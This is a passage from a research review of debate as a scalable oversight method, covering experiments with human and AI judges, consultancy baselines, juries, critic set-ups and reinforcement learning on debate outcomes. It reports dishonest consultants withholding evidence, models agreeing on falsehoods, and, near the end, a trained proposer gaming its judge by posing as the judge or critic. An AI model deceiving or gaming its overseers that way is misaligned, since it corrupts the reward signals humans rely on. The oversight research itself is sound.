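The first experiments found no clear benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The writers had at most 500 characters for each argument and picked one to three short quotes to support it. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotes, and some saw the quotes and the arguments. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotes. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit, and a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

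The two arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the team added a round of rebuttals. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues selected the better half of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges who read the arguments and rebuttals chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7%, and abstained on the rest. Judges who had only the story and the quotes were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers changed the scoring so that abstaining scored better unless a judge was at least 75% sure, the share of right answers was 64.7% with arguments and 66.7% without. None of these differences was statistically significant. The study was small, and judges without arguments were already right on about four in five of the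 questions they answered, which limited how much the arguments could help.

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. They hid the story completely, let the judge question the debaters, and let the debate run until the judge chose to stop. They also recruited skilled debaters. Of the 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Debaters could use 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotes, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. They left out questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, since a debater could settle those with one quote.

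Judges gave a probability for each answer, and their score at the end was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the probability they gave the right answer and *t* is the number of times they had asked for another round. A judge who put 95% on the right answer lost 0.07 points, one who put 50% on it lost a full point, and one who put 20% on it lost 2.3. Overconfidence was therefore expensive, and another round was worth its small price only if the judge expected to learn something.

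With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies. In debates, 46% of the judges' errors occurred because the honest debater missed an important argument or quote, which a better debater would presumably have found. In consultancies, 52% of the errors occurred because the consultant kept the relevant evidence from the judge, and a more skilled liar would do that more often. Michael and colleagues conclude that as debaters and consultants become more skilled, judges should become more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

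Debate and consultancy did not differ when GPT-4 did the arguing. This could be because GPT-4 in 2023 was bad at both debating and lying, or because the researchers had not prompted it well enough. The comparison between human debate and human consultancy is also weaker because the team developed consultancy only in June 2023, four months into data collection.

### Debates between more persuasive models

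Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got the result with models as debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies each had three rounds and a 900-word limit. The researchers kept 21 of 30 candidates as human judges, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts, without using the right answers.

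These judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after assigned consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. AI judges were right less often, at 76%, 54% and 48% respectively. The ten-point advantage of debate over consultancy for human judges was the same as Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, this time with AI judges only. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games. Debaters did better when they had the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive, so judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. In consultancy, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. A more persuasive consultant wins more often with both right and wrong answers, and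 by the formula above, accuracy falls towards 50% as *w*_right and *w*_wrong both approach 100%. Only one side can win a debate, so extra skill changes the verdict only if it helps one side more than the other.

This trend is the most encouraging result for the theory, because it suggests that debate could work better as models improve. But the contrast with consultancy is probably exaggerated. Michael points out that the AI judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would with a more sceptical judge. Later work with a better-calibrated judge still found the upward trend for debate.

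### Judges who already hold an opinion

Judges start with a view on most questions that matter, unlike questions about the plot of a story they haven't read. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and recruited 34 who held mainstream views and 34 who were sceptical of them. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They gave a verdict, went through three rounds of debate or assigned consultancy with GPT-4o, and gave a second verdict. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. The percentages below are the shares of right verdicts before and after.

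| Judges | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

According to the paper's summary, debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points, and sceptical judges by 4.7. These figures compare judges' final accuracy after debate with their final accuracy after consultancy, and the 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant. Compared with their own first verdicts, both groups gained about seven points from debate. The groups differed in how they responded to a consultant. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges who had started with the right one kept it in only 39.5% of 76 sessions, compared with 60.9% of 64 sessions for sceptical judges in the same position.

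Judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where lower is better. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges, so their results with human judges cover a single topic. The GPT-4o debaters had research sources that the judges lacked, which makes the experiment a milder version of the hidden-text setting.

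The largest recent experiment removes that advantage. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flight was not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, with no hidden document and no checked quotes. About half the participants began with a correct belief about the general topic (that supersonic aircraft exist, for example) and half with a false one.

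The experiment split 507 participants among five conditions, and the main result comes from 92 of them. Before the debate, 41.3% of this group chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Most of the improvement came from people with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. In the consultancy condition, which had 80 people, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

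The improvement after debate is statistically significant, and it is a gain over unaided judgement because each person's accuracy was compared with their own before the debate. It is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy, because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve, and the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be chance in groups of this size. A final score of 57.6% is also not far above guessing.

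Carro and colleagues then tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. For example, someone who read about the ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, but the difference was not significant. Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores of the two debate groups as a sign that the benefit transfers. The margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to settle whether it does.

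The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. With no implanted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, just short of statistical significance, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In another test, the researchers instructed the judges to hold a true or a false view of the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points from debate and GPT-4o about seven, while Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, since some of the AI judges did correct themselves. Carro and colleagues suggest that most judges had little to gain because they already had the factual knowledge. They also acknowledge that telling judges both to hold a view and to give it up for good reasons may have been contradictory.

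### Juries in place of single judges

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, propose that diverse juries could make it harder for a dishonest debater to exploit judges' errors. As Carro and colleagues relate it, the case for juries depends on the jurors making different mistakes. When each of three judges is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

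$$p^2(3-2p)$$

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote would be right 65% of the time, and a larger jury would do better. If all three share the same bias, the majority is no better than one of them. If each judge is right less than half the time, voting makes the verdict less accurate than a single judge's.

Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and counting their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. These are the largest gains in the paper, but they are partly a product of majority voting, which enlarges any change in individual accuracy that crosses 50%. Individual judges improved by only 13 points. If independent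 judges go from 47% right to 60%, the majority in groups of three goes from 46% to 65%.

Discussing a debate did not significantly change people's accuracy in either of two conditions. In one, small groups read a debate and then talked it over for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading and was 62.2% after talking. In the other, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%.

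Discussion can make panels of AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing some to hold the true view of the topic and others the false one. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they didn't have to agree, an outnumbered judge who held the true view gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while one who held the false view adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion did improve the accuracy of panels of seven judges built from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the theory that juries need variety, but the researchers had also given these judges different personal backgrounds, so the different models may not be the reason.

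### The missing comparison with open consultancy

All of these comparisons used consultants who had to lie half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do when they know that a model is usually right. They drew questions from contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions after chatting freely with GPT-3.5, whose own answer was right on three of the four. Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate.

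Participants who had seen both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant. Neither group beat the model's own 75%. The arguments did make people less inclined to follow the model, and an analysis not planned in advance showed that people who saw them were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Oversight is most valuable on such questions, so this result deserves a proper test. A single round of argument is also very different from the debates that Michael and colleagues studied.

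In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, told them that the answers were correct most of the time, and had them spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. The list made no difference. Participants were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. In both groups, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant reasoned that nothing they had found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who saw GPT-4's answers.

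Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) repeated the statement in the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*. The later experiment by Carro and colleagues is not such a test, because it too used assigned rather than open consultancy.

The published figures suggest that open consultancy would be hard to beat. In the study by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, while people who judged debates scored 88%. If the questions were equally hard, someone who simply accepted the model's answers would have done better than those people. The gap is much wider for the questions that Carro and colleagues used, which the five commercial models answered with roughly 85–93% accuracy before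 seeing any debate, while people reached 57.6% after reading one.

Debate still has a purpose, because believing the model works only as long as the model is honest, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that. Roger, who coined the term "open consultancy" in 2024, had in mind a more demanding version, in which the model is trained to make its chosen answer convincing. That is closer to what RLHF may produce. None of the experiments with human judges described here compared debate with that version.

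### Evidence or argument

In a hidden-text debate, the judge receives arguments and selected quotes from the text. Parrish and colleagues separated the effects of the two in their first experiment and found that the quotes raised accuracy while the arguments added nothing. Part of the large gains in later experiments may therefore come from giving the judge evidence they could not otherwise see.

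In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges of debates were right more often than judges of consultancies even though they saw only 61% as much quoted text, so the amount of evidence can't explain debate's lead. The choice of quotes is a better explanation. A lying consultant can leave out the passage that exposes the lie, but an opponent who has read the story can show it to the judge. This is a real benefit of having an opponent, but it is narrower than the theory predicts, because the theory also covers disputes in which both sides and the judge have all the facts and disagree about what follows from them.

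The gain that Carro and colleagues found shows that debate can help people even when no document is hidden from them, but the debaters were still supplying facts. In the debate on supersonic aircraft, the honest side mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, which is decisive for anyone who didn't know it and believes it. The other side was free to invent a fact of its own, and the judges had no checked quotes to rely on, which may be one reason their final accuracy was so much lower than in the hidden-text experiments. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. One could test this directly by hiding the story from two groups of judges, showing both groups the quotes that the debaters chose, and letting only one group read the arguments.

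## Experiments in which weaker AI models judge debates

Researchers often have a weaker language model judge debates between stronger ones, because separating the effect of arguments from the effect of evidence takes many debates on many kinds of question, and human judges are slow and expensive. With a model as judge, they can run thousands of debates, show each one to the judge twice with the sides swapped, and substitute a stronger or weaker judge to see how much its ability affects the results.

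These results apply only partly to human judges. AI judges have biases, such as favouring longer answers or text that resembles their own. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debates that helped people did not help most of the AI judges. An AI judge may also get a question right because the answer was in its training data. In RLAIF, however, the judge is a model, so these experiments test the actual setup, at least before training changes the debaters.

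### Nine tasks, with and without hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest early test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. The test used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, as in the experiments with QuALITY. In five others, which included college subjects, mathematics and formal logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so the debaters' only advantage over a weaker judge was greater ability. The ninth task used questions with images.

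Judges did better with debate than with assigned consultancy on all nine tasks. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline, so they also compared debate with the judge's unaided answer. When an article was hidden from the judges, they did better after a debate than without help, though not as well as judges who could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. This fits the earlier finding by Parrish and colleagues that quotes helped human judges but arguments did not. Adding turns, selecting the best of several arguments and having the judge reason step by step all made little difference.

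The results look better for debate when the model chooses its own side. In open consultancy, the judge believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so the verdicts would be useless as a reward. Kenton and colleagues compared this with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would have given anyway and an opponent has to defend the other. The judge was slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the model's answer was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong.

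The weak results don't settle whether debate works, for two reasons. The debaters had not been trained to debate, and the theory's guarantees apply only to debaters who have been. The judges had been trained mainly to answer questions, so they may not have been used to weighing two opposed arguments. Stronger debaters did make the judges more accurate, as Khan and colleagues had found, but the effect was smaller than in their study.

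*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that models with greater general capability were better judges of debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. The debaters' success stayed about the same whatever their ability. This is encouraging for a judge facing very persuasive debaters, but it assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other.

### A critic that is free to agree

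Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found larger gains on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem, and another copy of it, the critic, decides whether the solution is correct. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family accepts or rejects the solution. They compared debate with open consultancy, where the proposer argues without a critic, which is a stronger baseline than the assigned consultancy used in most earlier work.

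The tasks were 976 programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes a set of tests, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer from examples the rule that turns one grid into another. The proposers solved between 60% and 74% of the problems. A judge that accepted everything would therefore have looked fairly accurate, so Elasky and colleagues used a measure called *macro-F1*. Suppose the judge accepts *a* correct solutions and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* correct solutions and *d* wrong ones. Then

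$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+b+c} + \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}\right)$$

The first fraction measures how well the judge recognises correct solutions and the second how well it recognises wrong ones. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is 0.375 because the second fraction is zero. A perfect judge scores 1.

The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself, according to a review of the transcripts.

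| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy → debate | Macro-F1, debate without rebuttals | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.766 → 0.906 | 0.896 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.615 → 0.773 | 0.761 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 → 0.833 | 0.846 | 99% → 98% |
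| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 → 0.791 | 0.773 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 → 0.739 | 0.752 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The size of the gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better in consultancy.

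Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three pairings that improved, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. These figures seem to be shares of all solutions, so the drop as a share of wrong solutions would be larger. For the larger Qwen pair, where about a quarter of the solutions were wrong, the published accuracy figures imply that the judge rejected about 28 more of every 100 wrong solutions. Reducing false acceptances is more useful for training than reducing wrongful rejections, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat the mistake, whereas rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward.

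### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions to explain why only some pairings benefited. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. They measure this *critic–judge gap* as the macro-F1 of the critic's own verdicts minus that of a judge that sees only the problem and the solution. In the pairings that did not benefit, the gap was slightly negative for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair, so the critic could add little or nothing to the judge's accuracy.

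A more familiar measure, how much better a model is at checking solutions than at producing them, didn't predict whether debate would work. It was positive in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed.

The other condition is that the judge must check the critique. On a logic puzzle, a critic might point out that the proposed rule gives the wrong grid for one of the examples, which the judge can confirm by applying the rule. The judges in the three successful pairings nearly always did such checks. The other two judges did fewer of them when a critic was present, and tended to summarise what each side had said. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether the absence of just one would be enough to make debate fail.

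When debate did help, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's own, so a developer could have used the critic's verdicts directly and done about as well. A judge is useful only if it can resist a critic that is wrong, and these judges did this badly. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop must come from problem difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on hard problems. The reviewers found independent checking in 98% of this judge's *correct* verdicts, but that figure doesn't show how well the checking worked when the critic misled the judge.

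Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues also gave the judge a second independent consultant in two pairings on code, but this did not close the gap to debate, so more argument for a solution does not replace a critique. For labelling answers, they recommend the shorter procedure of one solution, one critique and one verdict. But the theory of debate relies on rebuttals to break a dispute down into something the judge can settle, and the rebuttals did not do this in the experiment. They could still be useful in training, which the experiment did not cover.

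Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis based on five pairings. The pairings that benefited also had more capable models, so the two conditions may just be signs of general ability. That would fit what Elasky and Nakasako found in February 2026, when debate gave no meaningful benefit with weaker pairs, such as GPT-5-mini arguing before GPT-5-nano. Every judge also came from the same model family as its debaters, so it may have shared their blind spots.

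In June 2026 they added three pairings on competition mathematics. Debate beat consultancy in two of them, raising macro-F1 from 0.535 to 0.690 for the larger Qwen pair and from 0.682 to 0.746 for gpt-oss, which had not benefited on code. Much of the difference arose because the consultant's speeches made the judges worse. Judges that saw only the solution, with no speech defending it, scored 0.641 and 0.750, so debate beat them by about 0.05 for the Qwen pair and was about level with them for gpt-oss. On code and logic, debate beat judges that saw only the solution by 15 to 19 points in the three successful pairings.

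### Is it still a debate?

In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the post in which Elasky and colleagues presented their results, a researcher who had worked on adversarial debate objected that the critic may agree with the proposer, so the set-up is really a grader with some assistance. He argued that research on oversight needs to test debaters who are trying to beat each other. He also suspected that macro-F1 made debate look better than it was, because the metric favours judges who split their verdicts more evenly between acceptance and rejection, even if they are guessing.

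They accepted that their debate is collaborative, but defended it as the fairest comparison with open consultancy. They also plan to train models in both kinds of game. In their version, the proposer and critic would compete for reward when they disagree, get nothing when they agree on a correct verdict, and both lose when they agree on a wrong one. To check how much of the gain came from how often judges accepted solutions, they calculated what judges guessing at random would score with the same acceptance rates. For the larger Qwen pair, guessing would score 0.498 with debate's acceptance rate and 0.487 with consultancy's, so the difference in acceptance rates accounts for about one point of the 14-point gain. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairings.

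The reply about the measure is convincing, but the objection about opposition stands because no model in the experiment had a reason to deceive the judge. The gains show that an honest second opinion can improve a weak judge's verdicts. The experiment didn't test whether an opponent can protect the judge from a model that is trying to deceive it.

Most of these debates were also free-form, meaning that the debaters wrote ordinary prose and, unlike in the prover-estimator protocol, did not have to split their claims into parts. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

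### Letting the models settle it themselves

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have models cooperate instead of opposing each other. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the *crux*, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns. The weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

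Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 cases from very hard multiple-choice exams, keeping only questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right 19.6% of the time on their own. They reached 49.2% after a debate in which each model had to defend its first answer, 57.0% after reading a separate case from each model, and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. Since one of the two proposed answers was always correct, choosing between them at random would have given 50%, so on average the debates did not help these judges choose.

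The new method, disagreement resolution, beat debate by 21.3 points when GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 argued, but by only 4.3 points when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did. With the latter pair, two separate cases worked better than either debate or disagreement resolution. Stronger judges did slightly worse with disagreement resolution than with debate.

There is a simple reason why the method suits weak judges. Leaving out rare slips, the judge's accuracy is

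$$P(\text{both end up right}) + q\,P(\text{they still disagree})$$

where *q* is how often the judge picks the right side of an unresolved dispute. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. The second term therefore hardly matters, and neither does the judge. When the models agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge almost always follows them.

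Always trusting the better model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution was right on average. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest and argue that debate is similarly vulnerable if they are not. This comparison seems too generous to their method, because two dishonest models could agree on a falsehood, which the zero-sum rule in debate is meant to prevent.

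### When checking misleads the judge

A small experiment with invented worlds found that giving judges a way to check claims can hinder them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one honest and one dishonest, debated 106 questions about the history and politics of fictional continents, three times each. The debaters had a description of the world in question, which the judge couldn't see. The judge could ask another model a few times whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

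A judge of the same size as the debaters sided with the dishonest one in 1.9% of debates when no questions were allowed, 9.4% with two questions and 5.3% with five. A much smaller judge, with eight billion parameters, did so in 18.6%, 26.1% and 23.0% of debates, respectively. The larger judge made no errors with 20 questions, but that test covered only 39 debates.

The larger judge's new errors came mostly from misleading answers by the checker. In one case the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, but the checker answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying. A better checker would prevent some of these errors. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater on everything else. People also make this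 mistake, and a better checker would not prevent it. A judge that knew nothing about the world ruled against the dishonest debaters 98% of the time, so the experiment can't show how much harm a more persuasive one could do this way.

### Testing the judge before trusting it

Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before using debate to label answers to a new kind of question. The audit should test whether the critic recognises correct answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Recchia and colleagues propose a simpler baseline that any oversight method should beat, in which evaluators answer the questions they can and defer to the model on the rest.

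A developer could do all of this with one set of answers whose correctness is already known. The judge rates the answers alone, the critic rates them, and then the judge rates them again with the critique in front of it. If the judge scores no higher with the critique than without it, the critique doesn't help the judge. If the judge with the critique scores no higher than the critic, the developer could use the critic's verdicts directly, provided the critic is honest. To test how the judge handles a dishonest critic, the developer has to include some persuasive but wrong critiques and count how many the judge rejects. The set has to be fairly large. With 120 logic puzzles, the margin of error around a 14-point gain in balanced accuracy (the average of the judge's success rates on correct and on wrong solutions) ran from 6 to 22 points. No such set exists for open research questions. The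 nearest substitute is older questions that researchers have since settled, and the models must not have seen the answers in training.

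## Training models by reinforcement learning on debate outcomes

Apart from Guan and Hou's small test of prover-estimator debate, the experiments described so far used models that had not been trained to debate, although the original proposal depends on that training. A model trained through many thousands of debates may become more accurate because wrong answers lose, or it may only become better at persuading the judge. Since 2024, several groups have tried to find out which happens.

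### One step of training

In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained one model to act as both proposer and critic on mathematics problems. In each role, the model reasons privately before writing its solution or critique. A weaker model, which training does not change, judges them by voting eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − *r*.

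To compare responses, the program picks one turn at random, holds the earlier turns fixed and samples several responses at that turn. If three solutions to the same problem receive rewards of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, a typical algorithm compares each reward with the average of 0.5, then makes the first solution more likely and the third less likely. It compares critiques of the same solution in the same way. About half of each batch trains the model as proposer and half as critic, and both halves update the same parameters.

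As in the original proposal, Kenton and colleagues use only the proposer's first answer after deployment, so they measure success by how often the trained proposer is right. They don't require the critic to be honest, and compare it to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the truth.

Training can succeed even when the judge's accuracy is poor. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training favours correct answers.

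Researchers keep the correct answers out of training but need them to measure the proposer's accuracy. All the main results below therefore come from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, programming and questions about a story.

### The first positive result

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show that training debaters can help a judge, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. A 2023 attempt had found no significant gain. In the 2024 experiment, two copies of Llama-3-8B debated stories from QuALITY in the hidden-text setting, each defending an assigned answer in two speeches. The researchers fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts because the original model sided with a consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant had any training.

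They trained the debaters by *preference optimisation*, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of responses labelled with the better one and needs no live reward. At each turn the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the program played the debate to its end from each. A speech's value *r* was the judge's average final confidence in that side. Arnesen and colleagues turned the difference between two values into a probability that one speech is better:

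$$P(\text{speech 1 is better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma (r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The debate training uses a γ of 7. If one speech leads to an average confidence of 60% and the other to 50%, the model learns to prefer the first with a probability of about 67%. The usual method records only which speech is better, so a small difference in confidence counts as much as a large one.

The trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version it was trained from. The judge was also right four percentage points more often across 433 questions when the trained model debated itself. Training a consultant raised its success rate with the judge from 36% to about 50% but did not make the judge more accurate.

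The debaters improved mainly by presenting more evidence. Their speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words after training, while the trained consultant mostly repeated the quotes from its first speech. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which they had not trained against (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so they had probably learned to exploit the trained judge's quirks.

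Rebuttals contributed little, as in the experiments with untrained debaters. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge a separate case for each answer, written by models that could not see each other's arguments. The judge was right 75% of the time with these cases and 77% with debates, and it did as well after one round of debate as after two. The experiment could not show whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate, which is what matters most for training, because the debaters had to defend whichever answer they were given.

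### Training a model to solve problems

In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer chose its own answer. The trained model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems, which the researchers set aside from training, by itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

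The experiment compared three rewards: the judge's votes after reading only the solution, its votes after also reading a critique, and a check of the solution against the true answer. Training with the true answers gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge's votes could achieve.

To follow the judge during training, they used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*. If the judge accepts *a* correct solutions and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* correct solutions and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is

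$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)}}$$

The correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the solutions' correctness is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If the judge later accepts 69 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.29, even though the share of accepted solutions, and with it the reward, has risen from 75% to 94%.

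Training without a critic followed this pattern. The coefficient fell steadily while the reward rose, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate thus recovered

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

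of the gap between training on the unaided judge's votes and training on the truth.

The 45% is less impressive than it sounds, because the gap is under five points and only one run used the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as if they were independent.

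Holding accuracy near its peak has more practical value, because a developer who has no true answers to check against cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, and the rising reward makes further training look worthwhile. Debate reduces the damage from training too long but needs more training to reach peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems.

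Without a critic, the proposer often wrote comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic present, these comments and the proposer's other tricks for swaying the judge did not appear in this form, though the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

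Two simpler remedies failed. The proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge had to choose the better of two solutions. When the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner.

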